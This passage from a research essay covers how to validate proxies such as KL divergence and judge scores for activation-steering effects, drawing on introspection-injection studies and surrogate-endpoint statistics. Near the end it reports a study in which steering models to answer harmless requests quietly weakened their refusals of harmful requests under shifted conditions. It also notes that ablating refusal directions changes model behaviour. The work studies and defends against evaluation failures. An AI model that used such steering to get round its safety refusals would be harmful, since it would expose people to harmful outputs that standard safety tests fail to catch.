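3. They add a question about whether the model detects an injected thought, followed by the words "The answer is".
4. They read the probability that the next token is "yes".

The experiment was run with and without a document in the first turn. The document explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of a paper on introspection. The table gives averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

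| First turn | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document about introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

Without the document, the model denies the injection in almost every sampled answer. Distinguishing a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3% by sampling would take about 39,000 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of a significant result. Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids the need for such large samples.

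With the document, sampling would reveal the difference quickly, but greedy decoding might not, because an average of 39.9% doesn't show how often "yes" became the most probable token.

The document's effect depends on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model answered "yes" in 97% of cases without an injection. In the main model, when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was highest (84%) with a document of meaningless Latin filler, so an explanation wasn't always necessary.

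### What KL on the same text misses

Neither study measured KL, but its value can be inferred from their designs. Suppose a researcher saves a transcript from Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text experiment and later runs it through the unsteered model. The hidden state that affected the choice no longer exists, and the text is the same in every condition, so the predictions are identical and the KL between conditions is exactly zero.

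KL measured on the zone descriptions during steering would be positive, but it would reflect changes in how the model predicts that text, not which zone the model will choose.

To measure the effect on the choice, the researcher has to keep both caches and compare predictions where the choice is made. In the published session, with the two names sharing nearly all the probability, forward KL at the choice would be about 0.13 nats. Averaged over the roughly 840 tokens of the descriptions, it would add only 0.00015 nats to the per-token KL.

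Even when the cache is kept, the measured KL can be close to zero if the text never raises the relevant question. Using Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' average probabilities, and treating the next token as either "yes" or anything else, the forward KL is about 0.0002 nats without the document and 0.47 nats with it. (The average KL over the full vocabulary must be at least as large.) Adding the document to the prompt therefore makes this KL more than 2,000 times larger for the same set of vectors. A researcher who measured KL only without the document would have seen almost no effect from the injection.

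Information present in earlier layers can also be missing from the final prediction. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which passes intermediate activations through the unembedding as though they came from the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. KL divergence at the output measures only the effect that remains after that drop.

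A signal with little effect on the current output could still affect behaviour after another intervention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing directions associated with refusal makes models better at detecting injections. For Gemma-3-27B, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. But a logit-lens reading is also a proxy, and a high reading alone doesn't show that the model will act on the information.

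### Yes-or-no scores and baseline confidence

The rise in "yes" may simply occur because steering makes a confident "no" less confident whatever the question, as *Introspection or confusion?* had already argued. *Introspection or entropy* tests this explanation in 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths.

The control is a factual question whose answer is plainly "no", such as whether the Earth is flat. An injected concept like "oceans" gives the model no reason to change its answer. If steering moves this question as much as the one about injected thoughts, the movement is no evidence of detection. Let $g$ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The study's score compares the two changes:

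$$\big(g^{\text{steered}}_{\text{detect}} - g_{\text{detect}}\big) - \big(g^{\text{steered}}_{\text{fact}} - g_{\text{fact}}\big)$$

The score averaged 0.013 logits across the models, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but it varied widely between them. It was +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 in one with 32 billion, so the answers to the two questions did not shift together in every model.

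The gap before steering was the better predictor. Questions with a strong initial "no" moved furthest towards "yes". The study then reversed the factual questions, asking for instance whether the Earth is round, and in several models steering moved the answer towards "no". Steering that pulls the gap towards zero would explain this result, which a general preference for "yes" can't. Some models didn't fit the pattern on average, including Gemma-1B, where the reversed questions moved towards "yes".

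The same pull looks very different in logits and in probabilities. Suppose steering shrinks every gap by 30%:

| Question | Gap before | Gap after | Shift in logits | Change in probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −7 | +3.0 | +0.09 points |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | −1.4 | +0.6 | +7.9 points |
| Is the Earth round? | +10 | +7 | −3.0 | −0.09 points |

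Steering shifted the logits for the factual questions five times as far as those for the detection question, yet the probabilities alone would suggest that it affected only the detection question. Counting "yes" answers can mislead in the same way.

This weakens one of the controls in *Latent Introspection*. With the question used in the table of "yes" probabilities, the probability of "yes" on plain factual questions changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 logits, but the same shift would raise a factual question that started at 0.001% to only 0.08%. The control therefore rules out a general shift of that size only for questions that started above roughly 0.002%.

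Control questions are more informative when their answers are less certain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included four that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection moved the answers to these by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it moved them more than the answer to the question about injections. With the introspection document, however, the answer to the question about injections moved by 39.1 points, more than the answer to any control question.

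Baseline confidence also doesn't explain why the document matters so much. The average probabilities correspond to a gap of −6.2 logits and a shift of 0.4 without the document, compared with a gap of −4.8 and a shift of 4.4 with it. If a stronger "no" led to a larger shift, the shift would be larger without the document. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors raised "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors, so a disturbance of that length isn't enough on its own to produce the effect.

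### Does switching steering off remove the problem?

The two studies also steer at different times. *Introspection or entropy* keeps the vector active while the model answers. In a reply to the post, one of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* argues that steering during the answer adds noise to the logits and makes the concept's name more likely, and that both effects are smaller when steering stops before the question.

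Stopping steering before the answer prevents the vector from acting on it directly, but steering can still cause general shifts through the cache. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B only while it processed one earlier sentence. At the first layer and the highest strength, the "yes" gap rose by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Without the factual questions as a control, the adjusted detection accuracy of 97.3% would have looked excellent.

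The results don't entirely fit a pull towards zero. For injections from layer 8 onwards, answers to both questions moved slightly further towards "no" on average, even though the detection question started at −3.96 and a pull towards zero would have moved it towards "yes". General disturbance can evidently push answers in either direction, so using a control question is safer than assuming a correction.

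Hahami and colleagues then used tasks where a general shift towards "yes" would not help. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. Its highest-scoring answer was correct up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they steered two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the more strongly steered one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the vector in later layers.

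These results show that the cache contains usable information about where the disturbance occurred, but the model could produce them without recognising a concept. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention most to the altered sentence, which may be enough to make that sentence's number more likely.

### Detection without knowledge of the content

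*Introspection or entropy* offers a further argument against introspection. It injects a concept, such as "oceans", and then asks the model whether it detects a thought about either that concept or an unrelated one. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the concepts matched. This is strong evidence that the models don't recognise the injected concept, but a model that could detect only that something was wrong would give the same result.

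*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that models can detect an injected concept without reliably identifying it. It tests this by injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable responses and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Stopping the steering before the response barely changed detection but sharply reduced mentions of the right concept at later layers, so much of the correct naming seems to depend on continued steering.

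This also helps explain a failed replication. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* counts a success only if the model both detects the injection and names its content, and it finds no successes. A model that can detect an injection but not reliably identify its content would often fail that test.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do find information about content. With steering off, they asked the model to pick the injected concept by number from a list, and they shuffled the order so that a preference for one position, as in multiple-choice steering, couldn't produce the result. With the introspection document, the reading at layer 62 contained 1.05 bits of information about which of the nine concepts they had injected, out of a possible 3.17. "Programming" was almost always predicted correctly when injected, but it also made up 43% of all predictions, while "cats" and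 "bread" were almost never predicted.

The two findings are compatible because a trace of the concept can remain in the cache and influence a forced choice without the model identifying it as the product of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The evidence for a content-free alarm depends on how well the controls separate it from a tendency to agree with strange questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Ordinary factual questions would not have revealed this, since steering pushed the answers to those towards "no". Even at a layer and strength where the detection effect was clearer, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of usable responses and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections at a higher rate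 than either, which suggests some specific detection. But the same vectors produced those false answers, and researchers who asked only about injected thoughts would have counted all of Qwen's "yes" answers as introspection.

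## How to test a proxy before relying on it

A proxy is reliable if it leads to the same decisions as measuring behaviour directly, on interventions that were not used to choose the proxy. To test this, a researcher first decides what the proxy is for and checks the judge that scores behaviour. They then measure the proxy and behaviour on the same interventions, fix a decision rule, and test that rule on new prompts, behaviours and models.

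### Decide what the proxy is for

| Job | What the test has to show |
|---|---|
| Veto broken outputs | The proxy rejects most broken interventions and few good ones |
| Match doses | Interventions with equal proxy values disturb the test prompts about equally |
| Rank interventions | Among the candidates, a better proxy value goes with better behaviour |
| Replace a behavioural test | The proxy predicts the behavioural change from a new intervention |

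Evidence that a proxy works for one purpose doesn't show that it works for another. Researchers can use KL divergence to match the doses of different steering vectors even if it doesn't predict behaviour at all. They can't then use it to rank the matched vectors, because they all have the same KL.

Testing a proxy as a veto requires many successful interventions, because rejecting those is the serious mistake. All seven of Birardi and Paulo's successful swaps had a KL below 12 nats, but a rule that rejects a third of successes would also accept all seven about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a rule rejects fewer than 5% of successes, a researcher needs 59 independent successes with no rejections.

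Even a proxy for a whole behavioural test may be good enough for only some decisions. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a framework for testing proxies at Meta. In one case, the company wanted to know how product changes affected unpaid bills, which takes more than 60 days to measure directly. A model's immediate predictions served as the proxy. Across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the proxy's effects explained 82% of the variation in the real effects and had the right direction in 23 cases. (The published figures are slightly altered for confidentiality.)

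Meta approved the proxy for deciding whether an effect was positive, but not for estimating its size. The framework's predictions of each comparison from the others were off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error of a single comparison. Getting the direction wrong in four of 27 cases may be tolerable for a product change the company can reverse, but would be too many errors for a safety check.

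### What a correlation leaves open

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because trials often measure a quick surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion: a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. In practice, this essentially requires that once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome. For a proxy $S$, an intervention $Z$ and a behavioural outcome $B$, that means

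$$P(B \mid S, Z) = P(B \mid S)$$

KL fails this criterion whenever a steering vector and its reverse have about the same KL but opposite effects, as in Luo and colleagues' main experiment.

Few proxies could meet such a strict criterion, and later methods instead estimate how well a proxy predicts the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why this requires two correlations, one across patients and one across trials. In breast cancer, patients with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment had less than half the rate of later relapse and similar events. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events.

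Patients with milder cancer tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival whatever the treatment, so the two correlate across patients. A treatment can also affect survival in ways that don't involve the surrogate.

In steering, responses correspond to patients and interventions to treatments. Hard prompts may produce both high entropy and wrong answers, so entropy could predict which responses are wrong even if it doesn't predict which vector causes more mistakes. To choose between vectors, a researcher needs to know how entropy correlates with error rate across vectors, which can't be learned from one vector, even with thousands of responses.

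A correlation across interventions doesn't show how large a change in the proxy must be to predict a change in behaviour. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can conclude that the treatment also affects the outcome. Suppose past vectors changed behaviour by 10 percentage points per logit, with a prediction interval of ±15 points for a new vector. A gain of 1 logit then predicts a change between −5 and +25 points, so behaviour could move in either direction. The gain must exceed 1.5 logits for the whole interval to be above zero.

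### Check the judge

If a judge model scores the behavioural outcome, its errors can make the proxy look better or worse than it is. People should therefore score a sample of the same texts without knowing which are steered.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues did this for 1,200 texts from prompted, fine-tuned and steered models in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.78 for whether the text expressed the target concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. Good agreement on one measure is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on the others.

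In 176 cases, the judge gave full marks for following the instruction and the human rater gave only half. In many of these, the response merely elaborated on the prompt, such as by defining "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief". Rewriting the scoring instructions might fix this, but the researcher would then have to validate the judge again on new texts.

Perplexity isn't a safe substitute for a fluency rating, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can have low perplexity. Macocco and colleagues found that the share of distinct words in a text tracked the judge's fluency scores more closely.

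For a yes-or-no judgement, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's errors using two rates from human-labelled examples. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of texts with the behaviour that the judge recognises. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of texts without it that the judge correctly rejects. If the true rate of the behaviour is $\theta$, the judge reports on average

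$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will report the behaviour in about 30% of texts even if none of them show it. If both rates are the same for steered and unsteered text, the measured difference between the two is the true difference multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), here 0.6. The difference is therefore smaller but has the same direction.

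However, steering may change the judge's error rates. Suppose 20% of responses show the behaviour both with and without steering, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 in both cases. Its specificity might fall from 0.9 on unsteered text to 0.7 on steered text, perhaps because steering adds words that the judge associates with the behaviour. The reported rate would then rise from 26% to 42%, even though the true rate stayed at 20%.

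Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

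Lee and colleagues' correction works on new data only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether the behaviour is present. Fiedler's example shows that this assumption can fail between models, and it could also fail between steered and unsteered text. Researchers should therefore label samples of both, and samples from the control directions if the comparison includes them. If the judge barely does better than chance on any of these, no correction will make the result reliable. Luo and colleagues relied on human ratings for their main free-text result after their judge failed its accuracy requirement.

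### Measure both on the same interventions

Each data point in the test is one intervention (a vector applied at a particular layer and strength), with its proxy value and behavioural outcome. Darmon and colleagues report that assembling such pairs is often harder than analysing them, because nobody recorded the proxy at the time. Avoiding this problem in steering means saving the generated text, the forced text and the exact model version.

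The sample has to include interventions that the proxy rates poorly. In one of Meta's applications, experts had labelled accounts for scams, but other systems had already flagged most of those accounts. Scams made up 31.9% of the labelled sample and an estimated 3.0% of all accounts. One proxy agreed strongly with the experts on the labelled accounts, but when Meta reweighted them to resemble the whole population, the proxy detected only 17.3% of scams. Meta rejected it along with two alternatives. A researcher who scores free text only for the vectors with the best logit differences has the same problem, because they can't tell from that sample how many good vectors the proxy missed.

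The test also needs interventions whose results are informative in themselves:

- Control directions show what any disturbance does to the proxy, as they did for target recovery on the books dataset.
- The reversed vector shows whether the proxy follows the direction of the behavioural change.
- An intervention of known effect shows whether the proxy and the judge can detect success at all. A plain instruction in the prompt is often a good choice. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, and no activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.
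- A strength high enough to ruin the text shows whether a veto works.

### A correlation that reverses

Suppose a researcher tests four directions at three strengths, doubling the strength each time. Each cell gives the KL in nats, then the change in behaviour in percentage points.

| Direction | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 4 | 0.08, 14 | 0.32, 34 |
| B | 0.03, 3 | 0.12, 13 | 0.48, 33 |
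| C | 0.04, 2 | 0.16, 12 | 0.64, 32 |
| D | 0.05, 1 | 0.20, 11 | 0.80, 31 |

Within each strength, the rank correlation between KL and behaviour is −1, so anyone who used KL to choose a direction at a fixed strength would always pick D, the worst one. Across all 12 measurements, the correlation is 0.79, which makes KL look like a good proxy.

The pooled correlation is high because strength raises both KL and behaviour. Of the 66 pairs of measurements, KL correctly orders all 48 pairs from different strengths but reverses all 18 pairs from the same strength. Strength alone has a rank correlation of 0.95 with behaviour, so the researcher would have predicted behaviour better from strength than from KL. A test should therefore report the correlation within each strength and compare the proxy with strength alone, a baseline that Jafari and colleagues' regression lacked.

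KL could still be useful for matching doses across directions. At a KL of 0.08 nats, direction A changes behaviour by 14 points, while direction D changes it by about 3, a figure interpolated from D's measurements.

The researcher might also decide to prefer directions with low KL, but that rule came from these results, so it would need a test on new directions. With only four directions, a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 24. The three strengths aren't independent confirmations, because they use the same directions.

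### SteerCheck's six steps

Luo and colleagues' SteerCheck protocol tests whether a vector's effect is specific to the intended behaviour. It has six steps, each meant to catch a particular error:

1. **Fix the operating point.** The researcher chooses neutral prompts that don't overlap with the behavioural test, the number of tokens and a target KL. This catches comparisons between directions at different doses.
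2. **Set every strength blind.** Only the neutral prompts determine the strength, for the steering vector and the controls alike. This catches tuning that quietly improves the behaviour score.
3. **Plot effect against alignment.** The researcher records each control's cosine similarity to the steering vector. This catches a claim that one direction is special when many others work nearly as well.
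4. **Audit the scrambled controls.** The researcher reports how closely they resemble the original vector. This catches near copies, which limit what the comparison can show.
5. **Split the claim.** The score change, the advantage over controls, the effect of the reversed vector and the change in accuracy each get a separate result, for each model and layer. This catches a gain on one measure that researchers present as general success.
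6. **Calibrate before concluding that there is no effect.** The researcher builds directions of known alignment and finds the weakest one the test detects. This catches a test that is too weak to find a real effect.

Luo and colleagues require steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a positive claim, and steps 4 and 6 for a negative one.

Their calibration shows why step 6 matters. They built directions with a chosen cosine $t$ to the gradient of the behaviour score and gave them all the same off-target KL. The average effect rose from 1.70 logits at $t = 0.02$ to 4.27 at $t = 0.20$. Only $t = 0.20$ met their criterion for detection, which required at least three quarters of the directions at a level to exceed the 95th percentile of every control family.

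The test missed the artificial directions that had a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient, about the same as the real steering vector's 0.154. A negative result under this rule would therefore have meant little. The test probably missed these directions because many of the scrambled controls resemble the steering vector. When the only controls were the 320 random directions from the whole activation space, an artificial direction exceeded all of them once its cosine reached a value between 0.05 and 0.07.

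Too few controls can also make a test impossible to pass. With $B$ controls in each of three families, the smallest possible corrected p-value is $3/(B+1)$. Luo and colleagues first used 100 controls per family, which made the minimum 0.030, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They then used 320 per family, which lowered the minimum to 0.0093.

SteerCheck uses KL only to match doses and doesn't test whether KL predicts behaviour. Its six steps also don't require free generation, although Luo and colleagues included it in their study. A researcher who wants to replace a behavioural test with a proxy has to add a check that the proxy predicts behaviour.

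### Fix the rule, then change the conditions

Before looking at the final test data, the researcher writes down the proxy's threshold, the layer, how steering strengths will be chosen and what result would count as failure. The researcher can change the rule afterwards if they test the new one on new data. When Luo and colleagues' first rule for detecting artificial effects found only 6 of 18, they wrote another that found all 18. They tested it on the same cases, so the score doesn't show how well it would work on others.

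A proxy should be tested on new formats as well as new questions. Scores in *How Far Can You Steer?* carried over almost perfectly to new multiple-choice questions, but hallucination steering failed in free text. If the proxy is meant to work on new behaviours or models, the test should hold out whole behaviours or models too. Darmon and colleagues consider such checks unreliable with fewer than five separate settings, and find that the estimates usually stabilise at about ten.

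Yang and colleagues chose one steering strength per method using English prompts and kept it for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target behaviour often persisted in the other languages, but side effects tended to get worse, especially in fluency and relevance to the instruction. A test that tracked only the target behaviour would have missed the worse side effects.

The clearest warning comes from *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026). Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that look harmful, using five methods designed to preserve refusals of truly harmful ones. Most combinations of model and method passed the usual checks. The steered models answered more harmless requests, kept their general abilities and mostly still refused harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé then repeated the safety test with harmful requests in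 a form unlike those used to build the steering vectors.

The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the five methods. Safety is based on a classifier's ratings of how harmful the responses were.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, standard conditions | Safety, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7 | −4 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +8 | 0 | −13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +27 | −5 | −10 |
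| Gemma 2 2B | +13 | +4 | −14 |

Safety fell under shifted conditions in all 20 combinations of model and method. If a researcher had accepted any vector that lowered safety by at most 5 points in the standard test, 16 of the 20 would have passed, but 15 of those 16 lost more than 5 points under the shift. In Gemma, the standard test could not rank the five methods because all of them gained 4 points on it, yet their losses under the shift ranged from 10 to 16 points.

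Goyal and Daumé suggest that the shifted requests produce activations closer to those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to the shifted ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause. The study covers only one kind of steering, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it still shows that a standard safety test can be a poor proxy for safety on other requests. Adding the shifted requests to the tuning data might help with that shift, but the researcher would then need a different shift for the final test.

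### Report the uncertainty

A confidence interval should reflect how much the result could have varied with a different sample, and the claim determines what to resample. For a claim about new prompts, the researcher resamples prompts, keeping each steered response paired with its unsteered one, and for a claim about new vectors, they resample vectors. The sample size is the number of distinct prompts or directions, so a thousand responses to 50 prompts give a sample of 50, and 12 measurements of four directions give a sample of four.

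Pairing helps, but small samples are still uninformative. Suppose steering adds the behaviour on 10% of all prompts and removes it on 4%, a net gain of 6 points. The 95% interval for that gain is about −1 to 13 points with 100 prompts, and about 3 to 9 with 500.

The human labels used to correct a judge add uncertainty that judging more texts cannot remove. If the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 finds the behaviour in half of the texts, the corrected rate is 33%. With 100 human-labelled examples of each kind, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval about 21 points wide even if the judge scores an unlimited number of texts, and many steering effects are smaller than that.

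Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty an interval includes and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model. For a proxy, the report should also give results within each steering strength, results for the controls and every threshold the researcher tried. If the proxy is meant to replace a behavioural test, the most useful figure is a prediction interval for a new intervention, because even a correlation of 0.8 with a narrow confidence interval can leave that prediction very uncertain.

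### When to test again

A validated proxy can stop working when the available treatments change. Buyse and colleagues report that across ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available to patients whose disease had progressed, the figure was 46%.

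Steering researchers change their models much more often than doctors change their treatments, so they have reason to retest their proxies more often. Berg and Kaiser's comparison of training stages showed that further training is a reason to repeat the test even if the steering vector looks the same. A new layer, a new way of building vectors, a different decoding rule or longer responses can also change how the proxy relates to behaviour. A new version of the judge needs new human labels, because its errors may have changed even if the steered model hasn't.

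Optimising vectors for the proxy is another reason to repeat the test. A logit difference may predict behaviour well among vectors built from contrast pairs, but training a vector to maximise that difference can produce one that only raises the probability of the letter "A". The original test contained no such vectors, so its result doesn't apply to them.

Repeating the whole test after every change would undo much of the saving from using a proxy. A less demanding routine is to keep a fixed set of interventions with known outcomes, rerun them after each change, and score free text for a random sample of new interventions, including some rejected because of their proxy scores. If proxy scores and behaviour differ by more than the limit set in advance, the researcher returns to the behavioural test until the proxy passes a new validation.
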